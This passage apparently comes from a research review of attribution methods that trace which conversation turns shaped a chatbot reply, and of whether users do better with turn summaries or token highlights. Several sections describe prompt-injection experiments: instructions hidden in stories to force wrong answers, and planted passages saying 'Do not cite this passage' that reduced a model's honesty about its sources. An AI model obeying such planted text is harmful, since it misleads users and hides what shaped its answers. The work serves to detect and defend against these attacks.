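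### Why these checks favour removal-based methods

At k = 1, the drop is the leave-one-out score of the top-ranked unit. No method can beat exact leave-one-out on this measure, because it ranks first the unit whose removal causes the largest drop. ContextCite has a similar advantage on the LDS, because it fits its scores to the results of random removals and the LDS tests them on more random removals.

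Trinh and colleagues compared ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT (a faster approximation to leave-one-out) and the search method from *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025). With Llama 3 8B, on questions that combine several Wikipedia articles, the LDS was 0.87 for ContextCite, 0.76 for AttriBoT, 0.71 for TracLLM and 0.12 for TokenShapley, which doesn't measure the effect of removals.

These results are a good reason to choose ContextCite for finding out what would happen without a certain sentence. They are weaker evidence about which method finds the information a model needs to answer correctly. To test that, Trinh and colleagues measured accuracy on a set of computer-security questions, first with only each method's top three passages and then with everything except those three. With Qwen3-8B, TokenShapley's choices kept 72 per cent of the accuracy gained from the full text, and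 removing them lost 40 per cent. The figures were 67 and 35 per cent for ContextCite, 53 and 33 for AttriBoT, and 86 and 49 for TracLLM. TokenShapley moved from last place to second, perhaps partly because the questions were different. The Llama results in this test look less stable. For three of the four methods, every share is a multiple of one-eighth, which suggests that the full text helped with very few additional questions.

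A check that removes text can also repeat the mistakes of the attribution method it tests. If deleting a message makes the reply less probable only because the transcript now reads oddly, a method that deletes text would wrongly attribute the reply to that message, and a check that deletes text would confirm the result. A check that replaces the message with a neutral one would be more likely to expose the error.

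### When the model already knows the answer

Neither check reveals a problem when a message scores low only because the model learned the same fact in training. Trinh and colleagues studied this case by controlling what the model knew.

The researchers used 1,987 multiple-choice questions about computer security and assembled six relevant passages for each. Three came from texts they used to train the models further, and three from texts they left out of that training. When the models answered without any passages, the training raised accuracy from 42.2 to 76.6 per cent for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8 to 96.8 per cent for Qwen3-8B.

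They then compared each method's rankings of the six passages before and after the training. Their measure of agreement gives half its weight to whether the top passages match, a quarter to the overlap between the top two passages in each ranking, and so on. Identical rankings score 1, and two random orders of six passages would average about 0.3. Across four methods and three models, the scores were between 0.34 and 0.56, so some rankings agreed hardly more than they would by chance.

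The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all depend on the probability of the response, also fell after the training, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly. These changes are the clearest evidence that prior knowledge hides a passage's contribution. The reordering of the passages is harder to interpret, because the study has no control model trained on unrelated text, and six passages on one subject may be so similar that any further training would reorder them.

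Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to identify which passages the model had already learned. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they labelled a passage as known if it received less than an equal share of the total score. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they also considered how well the model could produce the response without any passages. The best result was 52 per cent correct, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This was hard partly because a passage can also score low if it helps little with the question or if the model learned the same facts before the experiment began.

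Trinh and colleagues call the scores unfaithful. If influence means the effect of removal, however, a low score is correct, because the model learned the same information in training and can give the same reply without the message. The low score doesn't show that the message fails to support the reply.

Wang and colleagues suggest measuring the probability of the output without any context, which takes one extra run. In a conversation, this would mean keeping only the latest request. If the target span is already probable without the earlier turns, low scores for those turns are poor evidence that they don't contain the information.

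### What one attribution costs

Tang and colleagues timed several methods on a single A100, a graphics processor for data centres. The table gives each method's average time, in seconds, for one target span. The shorter conversations, from ConFETTI, have about 2,100 tokens, and the longer ones, from TauBench, have about 7,100.

| Method | Flat, shorter conversations | Recursive, shorter conversations | Recursive, longer conversations |
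|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| AttnTrace | 3 | 12 | 17 |
| ContextCite, 64 removals | 9.5 | 23.3 | 70.0 |

Attention needs one run of the model for each flat attribution, AttnTrace needs 30, and ContextCite needs 64. Few people would mind waiting 0.2 seconds for an explanation, but the slowest recursive ContextCite run took more than 13 minutes.

Recursion usually took only about three or four times as long as flat attribution, although following three candidates at each of eight steps could require thousands of attributions. The increase is this small because most paths soon end at a user message, links from tool results to their calls need no run of the model, and the program analyses each turn at most once per trace.

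Memory limited ContextCite more than time did. Its program stored a value for every possible next token at every position of every shortened conversation in a batch. Tang and colleagues therefore capped a batch at 32,768 tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per value, a batch of that size still takes up about 10 gigabytes.

### More sentences than measurements

The ConFETTI conversations have a median of 77 sentences. For a conversation of that length, ContextCite's 64 removals give 64 equations for 78 unknowns (one weight per sentence and a constant), so many different sets of weights fit the measurements equally well.

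A smaller case has three sentences, two removals and no constant. With the first and second sentences present, the measured effect is 3. With the second and third present, it is also 3:

w₁ + w₂ = 3

w₂ + w₃ = 3

The weights could be 0, 3 and 0, or 3, 0 and 3, or 1, 2 and 1. ContextCite's penalty on large weights favours the first solution, because its weights have the smallest sum. This is right if only the second sentence matters, but wrong if the first and third each have an effect of 3. A third measurement, with only the first sentence present, would show which weights are correct.

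The penalty works well when a reply depends on very few sentences, which is why 32 removals were enough for the 98 sentences about Antarctica. It is riskier when a reply draws on many parts of a conversation. Tang and colleagues suspect that ContextCite missed many original sources in their flat test because the fit gave so few sentences a weight above zero.

Scoring whole turns largely removes the shortage of measurements. The same conversations have 16.8 turns on average and at most 35, so 64 removals give more equations than unknowns. This holds even for the longest TauBench conversation, which has 55 turns. The extra measurements also help average out noise, but they can't correct the assumption that effects add up, so two turns with the same information would still make the fit unreliable.

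### Three ways to speed up leave-one-out

Leave-one-out measures every unit directly, so it has no equations to solve, but it needs a separate run for each unit. If N units have T tokens each and the model has P parameters, the number of arithmetic operations is roughly

2 × P × T × N × (N − 1)

A conversation with twice as many units of the same length therefore takes about four times as much computation. AttriBoT, by Liu and colleagues, reduces this computation in three ways.

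The program first reuses stored results. If it removes turn 10, the model's calculations for turns 1 to 9 are still valid, so it only has to recompute what comes after. In theory this saves about half the work on average, and in practice it made leave-one-out 1.6 times as fast. The scores stay the same apart from tiny rounding differences.

AttriBoT can also use a smaller model in place of the large one. The smaller model receives the large model's recorded answer and calculates how the answer's probability changes with each removal. Scores from Llama 8B had a correlation of 0.94 with those from Llama 70B, and even a model with one billion parameters reached 0.88. For more accuracy, the large model can rescore the sources that the small model scores highest. Llama 8B's top ten sentences included 85 per cent of the sentences to which the 70B model gave unusually high scores.

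The third method is a coarse-to-fine search. It removes whole paragraphs first, keeps the few with the largest effects, and then tests the sentences in those paragraphs one at a time. For Llama 70B, the effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing its sentences. In a conversation, turns can take the place of paragraphs. With 17 turns and 77 sentences, testing every turn takes 17 runs. If the search keeps three turns of average length, testing their sentences takes about 14 more runs on a much shorter text, for a total of about 31 runs instead of 77.

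Together, these methods made attribution more than 300 times as fast. At that speed, it matched the sentences people marked as important only 10 per cent less well than exact leave-one-out did. With Llama 70B, no other method Liu and colleagues tested offered a better combination of speed and accuracy. With Qwen 72B, however, simple attention weights did surprisingly well.

All these tests used questions about supplied texts, where a few sentences usually determine the answer. A small stand-in may also have learned fewer facts than the large model, and would then give more credit to messages that the large model didn't need. AttriBoT is designed to reproduce leave-one-out scores, so it also gives turns A and B a score of zero. Liu and colleagues recommend deleting duplicated text beforehand, but in a conversation, treating the duplicates as one unit would be better, because deleting a user's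 reminder changes the conversation being explained.

### TracLLM's search by halves

TracLLM searches for a fixed number K of influential passages. It divides the text into more than K groups, scores them, keeps the K highest-scoring groups and splits each of those in half. It repeats this until every remaining group is a single passage. For 200 passages and K = 5, it scores eight groups of 25, then at most ten groups in each of five further rounds. One search needs at most 58 scores, while scoring every passage separately would take 200.

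TracLLM runs this search three times, scoring groups by the effect they have on their own, by the effect of removing them, and by a variant of the Shapley value. Each passage keeps its highest score from the three searches. The Shapley variant averages only the largest 20 per cent of a group's marginal contributions. In the dessert conversation, turn A added 3 in one of the six orders and nothing in the others, so its Shapley value was 0.5. The largest 20 per cent is just one order here, so the variant gives 3. Wang and colleagues argue that the other orders dilute the score of a text that matters only in combination with others. However, the dessert scores become 3, 3 and 4, which add up to 10 when the total effect is 4, so they are useful for ranking turns but don't divide the effect among them.

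Wang and colleagues tested the method on 100 long stories. They hid an instruction to give a wrong answer in each story, repeating it at five random places. They then cut the stories into 100-word passages and had each method select five. The table shows the results with Llama 3.1 8B. Precision is the share of selected passages that contained part of an instruction.

| Method | Precision | Seconds per answer |
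|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.21 | 464 |
| ContextCite, 500 removals | 0.78 | 648 |
| TracLLM | 0.96 | 645 |
| Each passage alone | 0.95 | 5 |

Estimating Shapley values directly from 20 random orders gave a precision of 0.93 but took more than an hour per answer, much longer than TracLLM's search.

Giving the model one passage at a time (last row) worked almost as well and took five seconds, because each hidden instruction was enough on its own to produce the reply. Leave-one-out failed for the same reason, since removing one copy left four others. TracLLM did clearly better than the single-passage method when two planted passages worked only together. In a version of this test with GPT-4o-mini, it found 95 per cent of them, against 14 per cent for single passages. These results are encouraging for tracing hidden commands in tool results, but a preference that affects only a few words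 of a reply is probably much harder to find.

### What a coarse search can miss

A coarse search can discard a group of turns before examining them individually. This is most likely when the evidence is spread over many turns.

Suppose turns A and B are in different groups. Removing either group leaves one mention of nuts, so both groups score zero and AttriBoT's search may discard both. TracLLM should handle this case better, provided the dessert request stays in the context, because one of its searches scores each group without the others.

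If two turns affect the reply only together and the search keeps just one of them, the next round won't reveal the mistake. In the example with the messages "my sister is coming on Friday" and "my sister can't eat nuts", neither had any effect without the other. If the search discards the second message, removing the first from the shortened conversation changes nothing, so the first appears irrelevant too.

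Attribution is hardest when an influence is spread over many messages. Suppose any eleven of twenty chatty messages are enough to make a reply chatty, and the search starts with four groups of five. Removing one group leaves fifteen chatty messages, so the reply stays chatty. Keeping only one group leaves five, which is too few. Shapley values would be equal for all four groups, so there would be no reason to prefer any of them. TracLLM would still return K messages, and a reader might conclude that those particular messages had set the tone.

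The high correlation between paragraph and sentence effects doesn't rule out these failures, because it was measured on questions where few sentences mattered. One additional run, with only the selected turns, can detect some of the failures. If the target span is much less probable in that run than with the full conversation, the search has missed something. If the difference is small, the selected turns are enough, although other turns may contain the same information.

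To find such duplicates, Wang and colleagues remove the selected passages, let the model answer again, and repeat the search if the answer hasn't changed. With ten hidden instructions and K = 5, the method averaged 2.11 searches and found 80 per cent of the affected passages.

### Closed models without attention or probabilities

When a company exposes neither a model's attention weights nor its probabilities, researchers can run an open model on the transcript instead, as was done with Llama for GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of substitution by using Mistral 7B as a stand-in for Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The attributions were somewhat less accurate than those from smaller models in the large models' own families. They could measure this loss because they also had the large models, but an outsider can't measure it for a closed model.

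The alternative is to rerun the closed model without certain turns and compare its replies. For GPT-4o-mini, Wang and colleagues replaced the probability in TracLLM with BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. When they hid an instruction in three places, TracLLM found 90 per cent of the affected passages, about the same share as it found for open models using probabilities. The hidden instructions worked in 75 per cent of cases before the researchers removed the five passages TracLLM selected, and in none afterwards.

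BLEU suits this test because the instruction specifies the wording of the answer. It suits the dessert reply less well, because "made with nuts" shares more word sequences with "made without nuts" than "nut-free" does, despite meaning the opposite. A better test for that reply is to generate several replies and count how many propose a dessert without nuts. If 19 of 20 replies do so with the full conversation and only 6 of 20 without turns A and B, those turns clearly matter. Small effects take many more replies to detect. Distinguishing 95 per cent from 90 per cent with reasonable confidence requires roughly 430 replies for each version of the conversation.

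This method also takes many requests in long conversations. Testing 17 turns one at a time, with 20 replies each, takes 340 requests, plus 20 for the full conversation. Asking the chatbot which turn mattered takes only one request, but hidden text can manipulate its answer. In a test with planted false information, GPT-4o named the passages behind a wrong answer with a precision of 0.88. Its precision fell to 0.50 when the planted passages also contained instructions such as "Do not cite this passage". A user can ask the chatbot first and then test the turn it names, which takes about 40 requests instead of 360.

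## Do people do better with turn-level summaries or with token highlights?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. A brief search covering work up to October 2026 found no experiment that gave some users of a multi-turn chatbot turn-level summaries and others token highlights, then compared how well the two groups did. The search may have missed one, but for now any answer has to rely on studies that only partly resemble such an experiment.

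A turn-level summary of the dessert reply might read, "The recipe leaves out nuts because you mentioned an allergy in your first message." Token highlights would show the whole conversation, with "allergic" and "nuts" in a dark colour and most other words in pale ones. The existing studies suggest that people like explanations in words, but there is very little evidence in them on whether these explanations help people find errors, predict what the chatbot will do or work faster.

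### A shopping chatbot that quoted its users

In the closest study, *What Did I Say Again?* (Schott, Hienert and colleagues, 2024), 135 people in the United Kingdom used a chatbot for choosing laptops. The chatbot asked each person about price, screen size, battery life and a few other features, then recommended one of 3,638 laptops. One group saw an ordinary product page, a second saw the same page with those features highlighted, and a third saw the highlights with speech bubbles next to them. Each bubble quoted what the user had said about a feature, such as wanting a "rather small and portable" laptop, and stated what the chatbot had searched for, such as 15 inches or less.

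These bubbles are much like turn-level summaries because they identify an earlier message and state what it contributed. The highlights resemble token highlights less closely, because they mark features of the laptop rather than words in the conversation. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Statement or question | No explanation | Highlights | Highlights and text |
|---|---|---|---|
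| The chatbot explained its recommendation | 3.04 | 3.26 | 3.96 |
| It gave information on how it considered my preferences | 3.30 | 3.42 | 4.13 |
| I understood the reason for the recommendation | 4.00 | 4.09 | 4.29 |
| How easy was it to understand the reason? | 3.96 | 4.00 | 4.38 |
| How confident are you in your decision? | 3.79 | 4.02 | 4.00 |
| The chatbot helped me find a suitable product | 3.70 | 3.60 | 3.89 |

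The group with text rated the first two statements significantly higher than both other groups did. It also found the reason easier to understand than the group with no explanation did, but its advantage over the group with highlights alone was not quite significant (p = 0.053). The groups didn't differ significantly on the other three items, and highlights alone made no significant difference on any item compared with no explanation.

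The two clearest results are also the least surprising, since people who have just read an explanation will naturally agree that the chatbot explained itself. It is more useful to know whether they understood the recommendation, and the difference there was small. The study also had no group that saw only text, so we can't tell whether the highlights added anything to it.

About 15 per cent of the people who saw speech bubbles complained that the text stated the obvious. Most of them had given the chatbot exact values rather than vague wishes. Schott and colleagues suggest that explaining only how the chatbot interpreted vague messages may be enough. The same probably applies to other chatbots. A user who wrote "no nuts" learns little from being told why the dessert has none, but one who asked for "something light" might want to know that the chatbot took this to mean no cream.

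Some participants said the chatbot had misunderstood them. One had asked for a 17-inch screen but received a recommendation for a 16-inch one. A bubble showing the search range could make such a mistake easy to notice, but the researchers didn't measure how often people noticed mistakes. The bubbles also showed the values the program actually used to filter the laptops. Most chatbots can't offer this, because a language model keeps no such record of how it arrived at a reply.

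### Higher trust and better judgement

Fan and colleagues built a chatbot for teachers that uses attribution scores to explain its recommendations. The program selects the turn with the highest prefix gain and one of the teacher's sentences in it. The language model that made the recommendation then receives that sentence and writes an explanation, and the teacher sees both. Fan and colleagues chose this format because they think raw scores are hard for teachers to interpret, but they didn't test it against highlights.

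They did test it against no explanation, with 22 trainee teachers. All of them first used the chatbot without explanations to diagnose five pupils' behaviour problems, then rated their trust in it on a six-item questionnaire scored from 6 to 30. For five more cases, 12 of them received explanations and 10 did not. Median trust rose from 17 to 19 in the group with explanations and stayed at 18 in the other. The difference between the groups' changes was statistically significant (p = 0.026). A randomly chosen person from the group with explanations would have a larger increase than one from the other group about 78 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

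This is a fairly clear effect for such a small study, but teachers can trust recommendations more without judging them better. Suppose teachers trust good and bad recommendations equally, at 3 out of 5, and explanations raise both ratings to 4. The teachers are still no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. If explanations instead raised trust in good recommendations to 4 and lowered trust in bad ones to 2, they would be far more useful, but average trust across equal numbers of each would still be 3. Fan and colleagues measured only overall trust, and they acknowledge that their study doesn't show whether teachers make better decisions.

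They describe their result as broadly consistent with earlier research on explanations for teachers. One study they cite, by Wang, Bian and Chen (2024), examined trust, technology acceptance and cognitive load (roughly, mental effort) for AI that analyses classroom dialogue. Cognitive load is worth measuring here too, since people could trust a display and still find it tiring to use in a long conversation.

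A few researchers have measured performance. *SimXAI* (2026) describes an addition to TalkToModel, a system that answers people's questions about a prediction model. A user might ask what would happen if a patient's glucose level were 50, and then, "What if it was 105?" Across 30 sessions, users did better on objective tasks with the addition, and they rated the system higher for clarity and for keeping track of context. But both versions explained a prediction model through dialogue, so the result doesn't favour summaries or highlights.

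The LERG experiment comes closer to a performance test of token scores in dialogue, since people picked the right response more often when they saw the top-scoring words than when they saw random ones. However, the experiment had no turn-level condition, and participants were guessing a response rather than checking one.

### Which displays people prefer

MExGen is a method that produces highlights at more than one level of detail. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, start by scoring large units such as sentences. They then rescale the scores so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1:

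rescaled score = 2 × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest) − 1

The program splits a sentence into phrases or words only if the sentence's rescaled score reaches a set threshold and is among the k highest. Suppose three sentences score 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, the threshold is 0, and k is 2. The rescaled scores are −1, −0.25 and 1, so the program splits only the third sentence and scores its pieces. As a result, most sentences appear in a single colour, with finer detail only where it is likely to matter.

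The researchers showed such displays to 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. Each participant saw news articles with summaries that a small language model had written, and colours that marked how much each part of the article had influenced the summary. In one part of the survey, participants chose between colours for whole sentences and the mixed display. They chose the mixed display 56.2 per cent of the time, which is not a statistically significant preference.

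This is the only one of these studies that varied only the level of detail, and people had no clear preference. But both displays were highlights, the text was a news article, and the participants didn't have to use the colours for anything. In a conversation of 7,000 tokens, fine detail might be much harder to take in.

The same survey is a reason to be careful with preferences. It compared two ways of calculating the scores. One measured how the log-probability of the original summary changed when parts of the article were missing. The other had the model write new summaries and measured how similar they were to the original. After their automated tests, Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend the log-probability when it is available. Yet 64 per cent of participants preferred the similarity scores, and 31 per cent preferred the log-probability scores. Participants also judged the similarity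 scores the better explanation of how the model had produced the summary, by 57 to 35 per cent.

The participants weren't necessarily wrong, because each scoring method tended to do best on tests that used its own measure. But they saw only the article, the summary and the colours, not what the model would have written without a given sentence, so they had to judge how plausible the colours looked.

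The preference for text was clearer in a survey of 13 people by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), reported in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*. EMMM classifies the customer in a service chat as a person or a language model, so its explanations are for that classification, not for a chatbot's reply. Participants compared two explanations for each of four messages. One was a written report, with a word cloud, that described the most important words and what the customer was doing, such as stating the number of travellers. The other listed the most important words and actions with numerical scores.

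Participants preferred the report, with its sentences and picture, to a table of numbers in 69 per cent of the 52 responses. The figure was 71 per cent among people who didn't know how AI models make decisions and 67 per cent among those who did, but with so few responses, a single different answer would nearly close that gap. Both versions also showed the message with coloured words, so the survey didn't test whether people prefer sentences to highlights.

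The judge that favoured the turn-averaged features of Der and colleagues was a model, and a model's preferences may not match which descriptions people find useful.

### How people misread highlights

A darker highlight means a higher score, but colour isn't the only thing that affects how important a word seems to readers. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers to read highlighted sentences and rate how important the words had been to a model. The ratings also depended on the length of the word, the length of the sentence, how many examples the person had already seen, and how the scores in a sentence related to each other. Two words with the same colour can therefore seem unequally important. For example, a reader might misjudge the relative influence of "allergic" and "nuts" because "allergic" is twice as long,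 even if the colours were accurate.

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) later repeated the experiment with sentences from Wikipedia instead of restaurant reviews. It again found effects of word length and of a sentence's position in the series, along with effects of capital letters and the grammatical relations between words. It also found that the words next to a highlighted word affect how people interpret the highlight. The earlier effects appeared even when the researchers assigned the scores at random, so they must come from how people read rather than from a real pattern in the scores.

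Schuff and colleagues demonstrated two methods that compensate for the influence of word length and repeated exposure. Repeated exposure probably matters more than word length in a chat, where a user might see highlights after every reply. But the experiments used separate sentences, and in a transcript of several thousand words readers may overlook a highlighted word, which is a different problem from overrating it.

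### How a summary can misstate the scores

A summary avoids colours but adds a step that can introduce errors. After a method calculates the scores, a program or a language model turns them into prose. Suppose the scores point to the right turn in 80 per cent of cases, and the prose describes the scores correctly in 90 per cent. If the two kinds of error are independent, both steps are right in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of cases.

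*Saliency Map Verbalization* (2022) calls the accuracy of the second step explainer-faithfulness, to distinguish it from whether the scores describe the model. A text lacks explainer-faithfulness if it says a word is important when that word isn't in the input, or if it confuses words that favour an output with words that count against it. For example, the message "I said I was allergic to nuts, but the test came back negative" contains reasons both for and against leaving out nuts. A summary that gives "your message about the allergy test" as the reason would hide this conflict.

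A summary also has to leave things out, because putting every score into words would overwhelm the reader. Suppose turns A and B both mention nuts and have equal scores. A summary that names only turn A is correct but incomplete, and a user who deletes turn A and gets the same dessert may conclude that the explanation was wrong. If the top turn scores 0.12, a summary that names only that turn will also sound equally certain whether the next one scores 0.11 or 0.01.

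Language models make this worse because they write fluently about whatever they receive. In the system for teachers, the program chooses a sentence, and the model has to use it to explain a recommendation. The program's choice differed from the experts' in about 22 per cent of cases. In those cases the model would presumably still write a sensible connection between the sentence and the recommendation, and the teacher could not tell from the wording that experts had chosen a different sentence.

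One remedy is to write the sentences in advance and let a program fill in the gaps, as Yuan and colleagues do. This prevents invented words, but the fixed wording can still overstate the evidence. In one of their examples, 83.33 per cent of the customer's actions look typical of AI, and the report gives this majority as the reason the model classified the message as AI-generated. But the detector is a neural network and doesn't decide by counting actions. Quoting the user's own words, as the laptop chatbot did, is safer because the reader can check the quotation. Writing "this message had the most influence" is also more honest than writing "because of this message" when the scores support only the claim about influence.

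Asking the chatbot to summarize what shaped its reply, without first computing attribution scores, saves a step, but the result is likely to be less faithful. Monteiro Paes and colleagues had two models each summarize a news article and then rank the article's parts by their importance to the summary. They then removed the top-ranked parts, up to a fifth of the text, and measured how much the summary's score fell. The table compares each model's own ranking with that of the best-known version of MExGen, a variant of the LIME method, using the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better.

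| Model and measure | News collection | MExGen | Model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B, log-probability | XSUM | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| Granite 3.3 8B, log-probability | CNN/Daily Mail | 17.3 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, text only | XSUM | 12.7 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, text only | CNN/Daily Mail | 14.1 | 13.5 |

Like other removal-based methods, MExGen has an advantage in a test that works by removing parts of the input. The larger model came close to it on one collection, and models newer than DeepSeek-V3 may do better. But ranking the parts correctly is easier than describing what each one contributed, so these results probably make the models' explanations look more accurate than they are.

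### How much text to show as evidence

Highlights of single words and sentences appeal to people who want to check a claim, because short passages are quick to read. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can supply such precise evidence. They had four models answer questions about long documents and cite their sources in chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. Another model judged what share of the cited chunks contained relevant information and whether the chunks together supported the statement, and the researchers combined these two measures into an F1 score. They compared only statements that cited similar total amounts of text.

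One-sentence chunks did poorly. When Llama 70B cited between 8 and 15 sentences for a statement, F1 rose from 0.372 with one-sentence chunks to 0.667 with eight-sentence chunks. Chunks of four or eight sentences did best in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and amount of text. Overall correctness hardly changed, ranging from 2.3 per cent lower to 4.4 per cent higher at the best chunk size.

Part of the improvement may come from the scoring. A chunk of eight sentences counts as relevant even if only one of them is, so large chunks pass more easily. Wang and colleagues reply that their measure of support doesn't have this bias, and that support scores usually got worse at the largest chunk sizes. This is good evidence that bigger chunks aren't always better, but weaker evidence that small chunks are as bad as the F1 scores suggest.

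Their results also cast doubt on the idea that fine citations are easy to check. When models had to cite single sentences and cited 8 to 15 of them, they used about nine per statement, and the judge considered only 30 to 39 per cent of these relevant. A reader would have to find about nine scattered sentences, most of them irrelevant. When the researchers checked 200 statements by hand, they often had to read the text around chunks of one or two sentences, while with chunks of 16 or more, most of the work was finding the relevant part. This was an impression they didn't measure, and they regard the effect on human checking as an open question.

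The models chose these citations themselves, so the results concern which text supports a reply, not which text influenced it. They still help us judge whether a turn is a useful unit of explanation. A user message of a few sentences is about as long as the chunks that worked best, but a tool result of several pages is far too long. If it were named as the source, the reader would still have most of the searching to do.

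### Which format suits which task

Highlights should work better for checking exact details such as numbers, dates, names and booking codes. If a reply gives the temperature in Tokyo as 20 degrees, the reader wants to see the "20" in the tool result and compare the two. A summary could point to the right tool result but leave the reader to find the number, or it could misquote the number. Highlights also help readers find a hidden command on a web page that a tool has returned, because the command may be one line among hundreds.

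Turn-level summaries can make it easier to find where a misunderstanding began. In the conversation where the chatbot cancelled a flight despite the user's correction, highlights might mark "cancel" and "flight" in several places. A summary that names the first request as the source shows the user that the chatbot acted on that request and not on the correction. When information has passed through several turns, as in the airline's refund claim, a summary can also list those turns in order, while highlight colours can show only how strong each influence was.

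Text is also better at explaining how turns combine. Highlights don't help much if the user wants to know whether deleting turn B would bring the nuts back. Leave-one-out scores would leave both mentions of the allergy pale, and Shapley values would colour both, but neither display shows that one mention is enough. A sentence can: "You mentioned the allergy twice, and either message would have been enough." If a reply is chatty because the whole conversation has been chatty, one sentence can explain that too, while highlights would spread faint colour over everything.

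These arguments are about what each format can express, and people might not use either as intended. They are still a reason to combine the two. A chatbot could name the influential turn, quote its most important sentence, and let the user open the highlighted text. The user could then check the summary against the scores behind it, which neither format allows alone.

### An experiment that would settle the question

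A good experiment would have four groups: no explanation, highlights, summaries, and both. The laptop study lacked a group with text alone, so it couldn't separate the effects of the two formats. Both displays should use the same attribution scores, because otherwise a better result could come from a better attribution method. The conversations should be long, with some replies that depend on a single recent message, some on an early one, and some on several turns.

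Researchers could then ask participants to use the explanation to check whether a figure in the reply matches its source, name the turn where a misunderstanding began, and predict whether the reply would change if a certain message were missing. Researchers can establish the right answer to the last question by removing the message and generating 20 new replies. Wang and colleagues suggest recording success rate and time per item for human checking, and these measures would suit all three tasks.

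Some of the explanations should be deliberately wrong. If a quarter of them point to an irrelevant turn, researchers can measure how often people accept a false explanation, and whether fluent summaries make this more likely than token highlights do. Participants should also rate their trust in each reply. Researchers should then compare trust in correct and incorrect replies, since average trust could rise without any improvement in judgement.

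The experiment would need many more people than most of the existing studies. If people answer 70 per cent of the questions correctly with highlights and 80 per cent with summaries, researchers need about 290 independent answers per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 12 conversations per person, that would take 25 people per group if all the answers were independent. Answers from the same person tend to be alike, however, and a correlation of 0.1 between them multiplies the required number by 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1. The experiment would then need about 51 people per group, or just over 200 in total. Finding out whether the better format changes from task to task would take more people.

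Participants should also be able to continue the conversation after reading an explanation. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) points out that a user who seems to understand at first may reveal several turns later that they need more information. A questionnaire given right after the explanation would miss this. If people with summaries ask fewer follow-up questions, they may have understood more or stopped looking too early. Their answers to the three tasks would help show which.
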